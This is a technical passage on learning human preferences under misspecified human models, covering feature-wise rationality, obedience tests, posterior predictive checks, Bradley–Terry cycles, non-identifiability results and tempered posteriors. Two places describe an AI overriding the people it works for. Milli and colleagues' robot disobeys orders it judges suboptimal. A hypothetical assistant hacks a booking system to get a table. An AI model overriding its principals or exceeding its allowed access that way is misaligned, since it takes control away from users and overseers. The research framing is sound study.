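Using a single β assumes that a person is equally careful about everything. But someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay no attention to a nearby laptop. A fit test on the whole demonstration must then accept or reject the good evidence about the cup and the poor evidence about the laptop together.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient:

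P(path | wish) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the path and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is near zero, every value of θᵢ predicts the same behavior, so the demonstrations carry no information about that wish. They also can't show whether the person was indifferent (θᵢ near zero) or inattentive (βᵢ near zero).

The method finds such features by how much they vary across demonstrations. A person who is watching the cup's tilt will keep it nearly constant, while a neglected feature will vary widely. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the robot compares the variation with simulations in which a planner either optimizes the feature or ignores it. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a user study, the robot recovered the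 reward significantly better this way than by asking at random or simply collecting more data.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces extra demonstrations with choices between two paths, because people who struggled to demonstrate a feature once may struggle again. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features and erases what it learned about neglected ones. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 percent when questions were few. A designer can use the same idea to have a robot refuse part of a lesson, so that it learns about the cup from a demonstration but nothing about the laptop. This works only if the neglected feature is on the robot's list of candidates, since the robot can't detect that a feature was neglected if it isn't on the list.

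### A trial period of obedience

Milli and colleagues study the question of fit using a robot that treats orders as evidence and may disobey them. They define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* as the average reward it gains over always complying. A robot that always complies has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a positive advantage requires some disobedience.

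A robot with a correct model that acts on its average estimate of the person's wishes never has a negative advantage. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the optimal orders. Less reliable people can eventually gain more, but they gain it more slowly because their orders are also poorer evidence of what they want.

Milli and colleagues also gave the robot wrong lists of features. In simulations with ten options and ten relevant features, a robot with extra, irrelevant features still reached the maximum advantage, and was more obedient along the way than a robot with exactly the right list. A robot whose list was missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could be negative. They conclude that designers should err toward including too many features.

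That advice makes a fit test less informative, because the more wishes a learner can represent, the more likely it is that some wrong wish will explain the behavior. In the extreme case no test is possible. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any way of acting that gives every action some chance is exactly what a noisily rational person with some reward function would do. A fit test therefore works only if the hypothesis space rules out some behavior. Bobu and colleagues see the same problem and suggest more, and more varied, data, because a wrong hypothesis that explains one observation is less likely to explain all of them.

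Milli and colleagues' test uses a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if it had learned from that order alone and acted on its estimate. If it would have followed nearly all ten, it starts acting on what it has learned. If it would have followed only a small share, it probably has the wrong features, and it stays obedient.

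This works because some orders can't be explained by any preference the robot can represent. Suppose an assistant tracks only length, assumes that users want drafts either as short or as long as possible, and offers drafts of 100, 200 and 300 words. Neither preference explains choosing the 200-word draft, since a user who likes brevity would choose the 100-word draft and one who likes length would choose the 300-word draft. Perhaps the user chose it for its tone, which the assistant doesn't track. If the user chooses the 200-word draft in four rounds out of ten, the assistant would have followed only 60 percent of the choices, and it should keep doing as it's told.

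The robot has to use *maximum likelihood* for this calculation, which means picking the wish that makes the observed order most probable and ignoring the prior. If some wish makes the order the best option, a stronger version of that wish makes the order more probable, with the probability approaching 1. So as long as the robot can consider strong enough wishes, it will disobey a first order only if no available wish makes that order best. A robot that uses a prior might reject a sensible order because the prior favors a different action, so its disobedience would not show whether features are missing. Another advantage of maximum likelihood is that a wrong β rescales the estimated wish without changing which action it favors.

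In the simulations, the robot with a trial period did better than the one without when features were missing, and equally well after the trial when none were. But Milli and colleagues did not test the rule on people, and it has two weaknesses. First, a careless user whose wishes the model can represent perfectly will sometimes pick the middle draft by mistake, so the rule makes sense only where a correct model would make such choices rare. Second, the rule can miss a fault. When nine independent features describe ten options, each option is the best under some weighting of the features, so a robot that lacked just one of the ten relevant features would follow every first order and pass.

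### Comparing real behavior with simulated behavior

Statisticians have a general tool for asking whether a fitted model could have produced the data. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, describe how it works. A *posterior predictive check* has four steps:

1. Update on the data as usual.
2. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior and use it to simulate a new data set of the same size. Repeat many times.
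3. Compute some summary of each simulated data set, such as an average.
4. See where the same summary of the real data falls among the simulated ones.

If the model is sound, the real value should look like one of the simulated values. If the real value lies far out in a tail of the simulated distribution, the model is probably wrong in some way. The usual measure is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real data, which works like a p-value.

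For the drafts, the assistant would simulate, say, 10,000 histories of 100 drafts each. At odds of 6,200 to 1, about 9,998 of them come from "short" and have around 80 acceptances, while the other two come from "detailed" and have around 30. Only those two are likely to have 60 or fewer, so the p-value is about 0.0002. A plot would show the misfit more clearly, because the real count of 60 falls in an empty gap between the two groups.

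What the check can find depends on the choice of summary. Suppose the designer adds a third hypothesis, under which the user accepts 60 percent of short drafts. This fits the total exactly, but suppose the user accepted 48 of 50 drafts to colleagues and 12 of 50 to clients. The new hypothesis predicts about 30 in each group, with a standard deviation of 3.5, so both counts are more than five standard deviations from the prediction. A check by recipient would find this mismatch, which a check on the total would miss. The designer can use the faults in the checklist to choose which summaries to try: acceptances by recipient for a missing feature, by hour for haste, and by month for a change of mind.

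The check is lenient because it uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Zafar and Nicholls explain that a sound model will usually fail less often than the p-value implies, and a flawed one may pass. The check is most lenient with flexible models. If the assistant could choose any acceptance rate, it would choose one near 60 percent, and the total could never be evidence against the model.

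Testing a model on data held back from fitting can reveal errors that are missed when the same data is used for both. Suppose the user accepted 45 of the first 50 drafts and 15 of the last 50. A rate fitted to the first half is 90 percent, which predicts 45 acceptances in the second half, three times the actual number. A rate fitted to all 100 drafts would be 60 percent and match the total exactly, even though it fits neither half.

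A posterior predictive check suits value learners because it needs only a human model that can generate behavior, and every value learner of the kind described here has one. It also requires no assumption about β, but someone has to think of the right summary of the behavior to check.

### Preferences that no score can explain

Developers of language models often collect preferences as choices between two answers, and then fit a score to each answer. The standard way to do this is the *Bradley–Terry model*:

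P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisily rational formula with two options and β = 1. Designers can test one of its implications: if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C, because the formula scores all options on a single scale.

Real preferences sometimes do. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives two reasons. One person may judge different pairs by different qualities, for example choosing A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity. Or the data may mix people who disagree. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) constructs an example of the second kind, with three people who each rank three answers consistently:

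| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a cycle, although nobody in the group is inconsistent. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score. A system trained on that score would treat the group as indifferent, even though every member has strong preferences.

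Two diagnostics detect this. The first is *held-out loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts comparisons it wasn't fitted to. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 50 percent for every pair and has an average loss of 0.693. A simple tally of how often each answer beat each other answer predicts 67 percent for the usual winner of each pair, and its loss is 0.637. When the tally predicts new comparisons better than the Bradley–Terry scores do, the scores are missing a real pattern in the comparisons.

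The second is the *cyclic residual*, the part of the preferences that forms cycles. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of preferring A to B are r(A) − r(B). These log-odds must sum to zero around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, because each score is added once and subtracted once. In the example, each step contributes log 2, or 0.693, so the sum is 2.08, and no choice of scores can reduce it.

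Some cycles in small data sets are noise, so a test has to check whether there are more than chance would produce. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) runs such a test on language models' choices, using a condition that is weaker than Bradley–Terry. If A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C 84 percent of the time. The weaker condition requires only 70 percent, and it holds for every model in which choices come from comparing fixed scores plus independent noise. The language models' choices violated it significantly in nearly all the tests. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another model from the same family would therefore not have explained the choices. The test covered only language models, but the result matters for value learning because developers often use language models in place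 of human raters.

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, put several such diagnostics to practical use. They had two judges, GPT-5 and a smaller open model called M-Prometheus-14B, compare the answers of 20 language models to 80 questions in eight categories. Each question appeared in five wordings. For every category, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model and ran four checks:

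- whether held-out loss was worse than that of a simple tally of pairs
- how far the overall fit fell short
- how large the worst error on any one pair was
- how much of the preferences ran in circles

One warning counted as possible misspecification, and two or more counted as likely misspecification. With GPT-5 as the judge, two of the eight categories were likely misspecified and two more were possibly misspecified. With the smaller judge, none were likely misspecified and three were possibly misspecified.

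The checks gave mixed results. On average, the Bradley–Terry scores predicted held-out comparisons slightly better than the tally did, even for GPT-5, where other checks had raised warnings. One likely reason is that the tally has to estimate 190 separate rates for 20 models, while Bradley–Terry estimates only 19 free scores. With few comparisons per pair, the tally is noisy and can predict worse than a model that is somewhat wrong. A good held-out result is therefore more reassuring when there are enough data for the tally to predict well.

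Huang and colleagues then dropped the wordings that had produced the most cycles and fitted the scores again. For GPT-5, no category was still likely to be misspecified. The rankings were also closer to a public leaderboard, with the average distance falling from 0.068 to 0.056 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means reversed. Because the leaderboard was a separate source, this is some evidence that the discarded comparisons were less reliable.

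The improved fit alone would not have been good evidence, because removing the data that contradict a model always makes the model look better. If the contradictions came from people who truly disagree, it also removes their preferences. In the three-person example, dropping the third person would eliminate the cycle and leave a group that agrees on C over A, but it would also discard what the third person wanted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that where the cycles are genuine, the ranking is only the closest approximation that a single scale allows, and they recommend publishing the warnings with it. They also caution that the checks measure consistency, not bias; a judge that always preferred the longer answer, for example, would pass every check.

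## Faults that a test of fit cannot reveal

Suppose the user accepts the first 10 short drafts without reading any of them, so the acceptances contain no information about what the user wants. A user who wants short drafts would accept 10 out of 10 with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so a fit test would not flag the count. But when the assistant applies Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds on "short" by 0.8/0.3 ten times and reaches about 18,000 to 1, roughly three times the odds it got from 100 drafts in the earlier example.

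Estimating β doesn't help. Of the values 0, 0.4 and 1.4, the highest predicts ten straight acceptances best, so the user looks like a careful person who likes short drafts. If the user keeps accepting everything, the test will eventually show a poor fit, because "short" predicts some edits. The probability of an unbroken run of acceptances under "short" drops below 1 percent after 21 drafts, but by then the odds in favor of "short" are close to 900 million to 1.

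A good fit doesn't show that the evidence is trustworthy, because a wrong explanation can also fit. For example, a robot saw people protecting their bodies and wrongly inferred that they were protecting a laptop, which fit the behavior it saw.

### One behavior, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behavior, including biases and mistakes. A human model is an assumed planner. They show that even a learner with complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, which no real learner has, could not rule out any reward function. For every reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behavior.

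For example, imagine a user who keeps short drafts at any hour, rewrites long ones by day, and keeps long ones late at night. Most people would say that this user wants short drafts and gets careless when tired. But other pairs of wish and planner produce the same behavior:

| What the user wants | How the user acts on it |
|---|---|
| Short drafts | Chooses well by day, keeps anything at night |
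| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine |
| To do exactly what the user does | Always takes the best immediate option |
| To avoid exactly what the user does | Always takes the worst immediate option |
| Long drafts | Works against this wish by day, keeps anything at night |

These explanations predict the same behavior in every situation, so watching the user for longer can't show which is right. But the assistant should write short drafts if the first is right and long ones if the last is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that if the reward function could be anything, then whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

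Most of the explanations in the table look contrived, but a preference for simplicity can't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the wish and the planner. Any such program can also generate the behavior, by running the planner on the wish, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The fixed routine and the two explanations that refer to "exactly what the user does" consist of the behavior plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Simplicity also doesn't separate a wish from its opposite, because reversing two signs turns the short-drafts explanation into the long-drafts one. Both results hold in any programming language that can express these steps briefly.

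Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue, without proving it, that the contrived explanations are simpler than the sensible ones. A sensible explanation has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For instance, it must explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The behavior alone doesn't contain this information, and people from different cultures, or even one person on different occasions, judge such cases differently.

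This is plausible, but a tie between a wish and its opposite would be bad enough. A critic could object more strongly to the phrase "a few lines of code". The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. That could break the tie, but the proof doesn't show which explanation would need the extra bits.

### Assumptions and evidence that can break the tie

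Every working value learner chooses among explanations that fit the behavior equally well by assuming something about the planner. The noisily rational model, for instance, excludes a user who works against their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as a reasonable wish or a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. A designer could write a few down, such as "a choice that someone reverses after a night's sleep was probably a mistake". Since behavior can't confirm the assumption, the designer has to defend it on other grounds.

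Irrational behavior can even be more informative than rational behavior if the learner makes the right assumption about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so a learner can't infer her preference from that move. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the reward she values more, so a learner that knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her first step.

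Evidence about how a person decides can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These wishes are opposites, but either would explain the call. An observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence, provided the observer knew which part of her reasoning represented each. In practice, an observer would watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards, but interpreting that also requires normative assumptions.

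A third approach is to study people whose wishes are already known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes research on professional tennis players. The researchers could safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could work backward from the serves to the server's beliefs about which serves win.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) generalize the idea. Using behavior from tasks with known rewards, they train a model to predict the reward directly from the behavior, without specifying a model of the human. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as accurate as the behavior allows. The method also scored close to the maximum on an existing benchmark of flawed demonstrations.

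The method requires people to behave in use as they did in training. Volunteers who have been told what to want, and who know that a researcher is recording them, will probably read each draft. A model trained on them would misinterpret a user who reads nothing. Known rewards are also easiest to get by assigning people a task, whereas nobody has a list of what users privately want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that no model of behavior, whether hand-built or learned, will ever be entirely free of misspecification. It therefore matters how much damage a small error in the model can do.

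### How a small misfit can hide a large error

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines a distance between two reward functions based on how they rank all the possible ways of acting. A distance of 0 means the rankings are identical, 1 means they are opposite, and about 0.5 means they are unrelated. Ordinary numerical distance is unsuitable because a slight liking for short drafts and a slight dislike of them are numerically close, yet one calls for short drafts and the other for long ones. The limit that Hong and colleagues proved on the error in the reward is therefore less reassuring, because they used ordinary distance.

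The first result, by Skalse and Abate, is that any human model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward, including the noisily rational one, has pairs of almost opposite reward functions that predict almost identical behavior. An error in the human model too small to notice can therefore almost reverse the inferred wish. With β = 1, for example, a user who accepts 51 percent of short drafts seems to prefer accepting them by 0.04 units of reward, and a user who accepts 49 percent seems to prefer editing them by the same amount. Telling these users apart takes about 2,500 drafts, even at two standard deviations.

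Behavior can't separate the size of a reward from β, so an acceptance rate that suggests near indifference could also come from a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. A mistake about such a user could therefore matter, even though they appear to have little to lose.

The second result is about the human model's settings. A wrong β is harmless by this measure, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount later rewards, or about what their actions lead to, the distance can be 0.5 or more.

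Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. When a person steps right, she is equally likely to land directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose wish A gives her 1 point for landing anywhere to the right and takes away 1 point for landing anywhere to the left. Wish B takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right but gives 2 points for either right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, each step to the right is worth 1 point on average under both wishes, so they predict the same behavior. On a dry grid, where she always lands where she aims, she would go right under A and left under B.

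A learner that wrongly assumes the grid is dry will see her stepping right and conclude that she likes going right. This conclusion fits her behavior perfectly, but if she has wish B, it is the opposite of what she would want on a dry grid. The same problem arises whenever a person's beliefs about what an action does differ from the learner's assumptions, as with the supervisor who confused two switches.

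The example with discounting shows why the size of the error doesn't matter. Suppose a new reward function adds 90 points to one step and takes 100 points off the next. For someone who values the next step's reward at 90 percent, the changes cancel out and her behavior stays the same. If the true figure is 95 percent, she loses 5 points. Multiplying both changes by a thousand raises the loss to 5,000 points, enough to outweigh everything else she cares about. Someone at 90 percent would still behave as before.

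These are worst-case results. A single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them, and wish B is a strange thing to want. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the learner to plausible reward functions could remove many such pairs, as long as the true wish is still among the options. Their earlier work, as Schwarzer and colleagues summarize it, also gives a simple condition to check in practice. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can be relied on to find the best actions only if the person takes those actions more often than any others. Alice, who put off her paper for eight days out of nine, does not meet that condition.

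A designer with a lot of data has to tolerate some misfit, but these results mean a small misfit doesn't guarantee a small error in the inferred wish. The designer can check for this by comparing what the assistant would do under every hypothesis that fits within the tolerance. For the user who accepted 79 percent of short drafts instead of the predicted 80, the user still prefers short drafts under every hypothesis close to that figure, so the misfit is harmless. If the acceptance rate were near 50 percent, the user would prefer short drafts under some hypotheses and detailed ones under others, and the assistant shouldn't treat either preference as learned.

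### Richer models raise fewer alarms

The obvious remedy for the 10 unread drafts is to tell the assistant that some users accept drafts without reading them. Suppose it starts with a 5 percent probability that this user does so, whatever the user wants. After 10 acceptances, that probability rises to about 50 percent, because a user who reads nothing is certain to accept all 10. The odds on "short" are then only about 3 to 1, instead of 18,000 to 1.

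But a similar addition can do harm. If the assistant's model allows for any share of drafts going unread, it can explain the user who accepted 60 of 100 short drafts as someone who wants detailed drafts and leaves 43 percent unread. Such a user would accept 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.3, or about 60 percent. This explanation matches the data and fits about 35,000 times better than "short" can, because unread drafts can only raise the acceptance rate that "short" predicts, which is already 80 percent. The test of fit rejected both original hypotheses, but it would not reject the new explanation. Yet the user may have wanted short drafts and edited the ones to clients because of their tone. In that case the assistant's answer would still be wrong, but the test would no longer show that there was a problem.

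Rawat and Rust give the extreme example of setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This always reproduces the observed behavior exactly, but it mixes up what the person enjoys with what the person expects to gain later. It would predict that the person who spent 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal would keep working even if the goal disappeared. More data of the same kind would not correct this. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, without further assumptions, behavioral data identifies such rewards only up to a family of equivalents, however rich the data.

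Richer models are still worth using, since Milli and colleagues found that extra features did less harm than missing ones. The danger is greatest when the only evidence for a new component is the behavior it was added to explain. For example, if the assistant estimates the share of unread drafts from acceptances, it can explain almost any surplus of acceptances by raising that estimate. Measuring the share separately prevents this. A designer can also keep running the fit test on the simpler model, so that an alarm still prompts someone to look for the cause.

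### Evidence from outside the behavior

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why separate evidence is necessary. A user repeatedly chooses among options and comes to favor the ones that seem to work. Suppose the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, so that an option that works 40 percent of the time appears to work 70 percent of the time. The user then chooses exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 70 percent of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart. This particular bias doesn't change which option seems best, so it mainly misleads the observer about how well the options work.

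Confirmation bias is more harmful. A user who discounts the failures of a favorite option may stick with it forever even if it is worse, and an observer could easily mistake that for a settled preference. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer can detect this bias by making the favorite fail many times in a row, because an unbiased user gives up on it while a biased one tends to stay. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on what the user already believes, and the evidence so far consists of proofs and simulations, with no human participants. A public assistant also shouldn't sabotage its own drafts to test its users, but it can use several milder sources of evidence.

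Reading time is the most direct check for the 10 unread drafts. At a typical 240 words a minute, a 200-word draft takes 50 seconds to read, so a user who accepts it after two seconds has hardly looked at it. If eight of the ten acceptances were that fast and the assistant ignores them, the remaining two give odds of only about 7 to 1.

The assistant has to measure time in the same way for acceptances and edits. Editing always takes a while, so a filter based on total time would discard only acceptances. In the example with 100 drafts, discarding 30 fast acceptances would leave 30 acceptances and 40 edits, and would shift the odds to almost a billion to 1 in favor of "detailed". Timing the user's first click or keystroke reduces this problem, but a window can still be open while nobody is reading.

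A second kind of feedback can reveal faults that the first one hides. The assistant might send three detailed drafts among the short ones. If a user who wants short drafts accepts a detailed one 30 percent of the time, the chance that they accept all three is about 3 percent, whereas a user who reads nothing will accept them all. This also helps show whether the user has just grown used to short drafts. A written comment such as "too casual for this client" can expose a feature that the assistant doesn't track. The second kind of feedback is most useful when it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first, so a star rating given in the same hurry as the acceptance adds little.

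When the fault is that the user couldn't see the outcome, the assistant can record what was on the screen when they approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* defines the *ambiguity* of feedback as the set of ways the true value of an outcome could differ without changing the feedback. Suppose the assistant hacked a booking system to get a table, and the user saw only the confirmed booking. Their approval is compatible with any opinion about the hacking, so the assistant can learn that they wanted the table but refuse to infer anything about whether they accept the method.

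Verified outcomes reveal more because they show what happened, such as whether the restaurant has a valid booking, whether the code runs, or whether the client had to write back for a missing figure. They expose approval based on a false impression, and they can reveal systematic errors, such as a habit of favoring drafts that sound confident but contain mistakes. But many tasks have no outcome that anyone can check, and someone has to decide which outcomes matter. A quick reply from the client, for example, doesn't show that the user was happy with the tone.

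Later regret is the best clue that a choice was made in haste or under temptation. A user may accept a short draft at midnight and send a longer correction in the morning, or keep asking for something in the evening and delete it the next day. The assistant can't assume the later judgment is the true one, because the user may have learned something new, changed their mind, or judged a sensible choice too harshly because it turned out badly. Treating the later judgment as more reliable is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. An absence of regret is even weaker evidence, because a user who never read the draft may never discover its faults.

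## Giving doubtful evidence less weight

A designer who distrusts the 100 drafts can give them partial weight. If the acceptances carry some information, they should move the odds a little. Statisticians have several methods for deciding how much, but most were developed for problems such as fitting a curve to data, and not all of them work for inferring a person's wishes.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

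The simplest discount raises the likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule:

P(wish | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | wish)^η × P(wish)

The result is a *tempered posterior*. At η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and at η = 0 it is the prior. In between, η multiplies the logarithm of the odds that the evidence contributes. The 100 drafts gave odds of 6,200 to 1 on "short", and the natural logarithm of 6,200 is about 8.73. With η = 0.1, the logarithm falls to 0.873 and the odds to about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71 percent.

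Following work by Bissiri and colleagues, Jewson gives a reason for reducing the weight of evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η. The *log loss* of a hypothesis is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The ordinary posterior is the set of beliefs that minimizes the expected log loss on the data plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. The first term is smaller when beliefs favor hypotheses that fit the data, and the second grows as beliefs move away from the prior. This description doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Tempering multiplies the first term by η, so at η = 0.1 divergence from the prior counts ten times as much relative to log loss.

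With two hypotheses, the minimum is easy to find. Let q be the belief in "short" after the drafts and p the belief before them, and let Lₛ and L_d be the total log losses of "short" and "detailed". The learner minimizes

η[qLₛ + (1 − q)L_d] + q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives

log(q/(1 − q)) = log(p/(1 − p)) + η(L_d − Lₛ)

Over the 100 drafts, "short" has a log loss of 77.8 and "detailed" has 86.5. At η = 1, the difference of 8.74 gives the same odds as before, 6,200 to 1 for "short".

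One argument for tempering is that evidence fluctuates more than a misspecified learner expects. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a learner that considers only two success rates, 20 and 80 percent. If the true rate is 80 percent, 50 trials will favor the 20 percent hypothesis about twice in 100,000 cases, but if the true rate is 60 percent, they will favor it about once in ten, even though 80 percent is closer to the truth.

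The same thing happens with the drafts. A user who accepts 60 percent of drafts in the long run has nearly a one-in-four chance of accepting 56 or fewer out of 100, which would change the conclusion from "short" to "detailed". With 55 acceptances, the odds are 11 to 1 in favor of "detailed", and with 65 they are about 440 million to 1 in favor of "short". At η = 0.1, those odds fall to 1.3 to 1 and 7 to 1, which is a more sensible response to a chance difference of ten acceptances.

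A designer can also choose the learning rate η so that the assistant's stated odds match how often it is right. Suppose the designer follows up many users for whom the assistant reached odds of 6,200 to 1 that they wanted short drafts, and finds that 71 percent of them did. Then η = 0.1 would make the stated odds accurate. If 99 percent had wanted short drafts, η should be about 0.53. The follow-up needs evidence other than more acceptances, which would have the same faults.

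### Why a fixed discount wears off

A learner with η = 0.1 counts ten drafts as one. If the user keeps accepting 60 percent, the odds climb back to 6,200 to 1 after 1,000 drafts and keep rising. The same problem arises with any fixed η above zero. *Asymptotics for power posterior mean estimation* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2023) proves a general version of this result for models with a modest number of continuous settings. A fixed η below 1 widens the posterior, but the posterior mean still settles where ordinary estimation would put it. Tempering therefore slows a learner's convergence to the pseudo-true hypothesis but doesn't prevent it.

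A fixed discount is the right correction for repeated evidence, but not for evidence that supports the wrong conclusion. If ten drafts belong to a single email thread and the user made one decision about all of them, the assistant has counted one piece of evidence ten times, and η = 0.1 corrects the count. New threads bring new information, so the odds should keep rising.

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a discount that grows with the amount of data. They suppose that the model describes some idealized data correctly, and that the learner sees a slightly corrupted copy. Ordinary Bayes asks how probable the observed data are. Their *coarsened posterior* instead asks how probable it is that the idealized data lie close to the observed data, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence. The designer doesn't know how close, so the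 tolerance gets a prior of its own, an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. To a good approximation, the answer is a tempered posterior with exponent

α / (α + n)

where n is the number of observations. The evidence then counts as nα/(α + n) observations, which never exceeds α. With α = 20, the 100 drafts count as about 17 and give odds of 4.3 to 1. A thousand drafts at the same acceptance rate give 5.5 to 1, and no number of them gives more than about 5.7 to 1.

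To choose α, the designer estimates how far corruption might shift the data. A value of 20 means an expected divergence of 0.05, about what would result if haste and distraction lowered the acceptance rate from 80 percent to 67. Miller and Dunson's example tests whether a yes-or-no outcome occurs half the time, allowing for a shift of two percentage points, which gives α = 1,250. If corruption raises the recorded rate from 50 to 51 percent, ordinary Bayes eventually rejects the true hypothesis, but the coarsened posterior does not, however much data arrives. If the recorded rate is 56 percent, well outside the tolerance, both reject the hypothesis.

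The main disadvantage, as Miller and Dunson acknowledge, is that the learner stays too uncertain if the model is better than feared. This matters more when the hypotheses make similar predictions. With α = 20, a user who accepts 80 percent of short drafts, as "short" predicts, can still bring the odds to about 44,000 to 1. But if the assistant had to distinguish an acceptance rate of 80 percent from one of 75, the odds could never pass 1.15 to 1. Another weakness is that the cap limits how many drafts count but doesn't directly limit the odds, so a user who accepts everything unread can still push them toward 330 million to 1.

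### Letting the data choose the rate

Both discounts depend on the designer's guess about how bad the model is. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, *SafeBayes*, estimates η from the data instead:

1. List candidate values of η, from 1 down to a small fraction.
2. Take one candidate and go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Draw one hypothesis at random from that posterior, predict the next observation with that hypothesis alone, and record the log loss. (In practice the program computes the average over all possible draws.)
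4. Add up the losses, repeat for every candidate, and keep the η with the smallest total. If several tie, keep the largest.

The method depends on the random draw in step 3. Ordinary Bayes predicts with an average of all the hypotheses, weighted by belief, and that average can be right even when every hypothesis is wrong. With 60 percent belief in "short" and 40 percent in "detailed", the assistant predicts an acceptance rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 60 percent, which is this user's true rate. The average log loss per draft is 0.67 for this weighted prediction and 0.78 for "short", so a learner judged on the weighted prediction would score well even though none of its hypotheses is accurate.

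Grünwald and van Ommen call it *hypercompression* when the blend predicts substantially better than the best single hypothesis, because better predictions allow a shorter encoding of the data. If the model and prior are right, this almost never happens. The probability that the blend beats a hypothesis drawn from the prior by K units of log loss is at most e^(−K).

The *mixability gap* is the expected loss of a randomly drawn hypothesis minus the loss of the blend, so it measures how much the learner gains from blending. Suppose the assistant has even odds and the user accepts a draft. The random draw loses 0.71 on average and the blend loses 0.60, so the gap is about 0.12. At 99 percent belief in "short" the gap is only 0.004. The gap is large when the learner divides its belief among hypotheses that disagree, and a learner with a sound model can be expected to stop doing that quickly. A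 cumulative gap that keeps growing is therefore a sign of misspecification. SafeBayes searches for a rate at which a tempered version of the blend predicts well and the total gap stays small.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, the learner fits a curve to points. For each point, the computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it picks a horizontal position at random and sets the height to zero plus noise. On tails, it places the point exactly at the origin, with no noise. The right curve is a flat line at zero, which the learner's simplest model contains. The learner's only mistake is to assume that the noise is the same everywhere. Yet with 100 points and polynomials of degree up to 50 to choose from, ordinary Bayes fits a very wavy curve. SafeBayes sets η to about 0.4 and finds something close to the flat line. Ordinary Bayes also does well when given only the noisy points.

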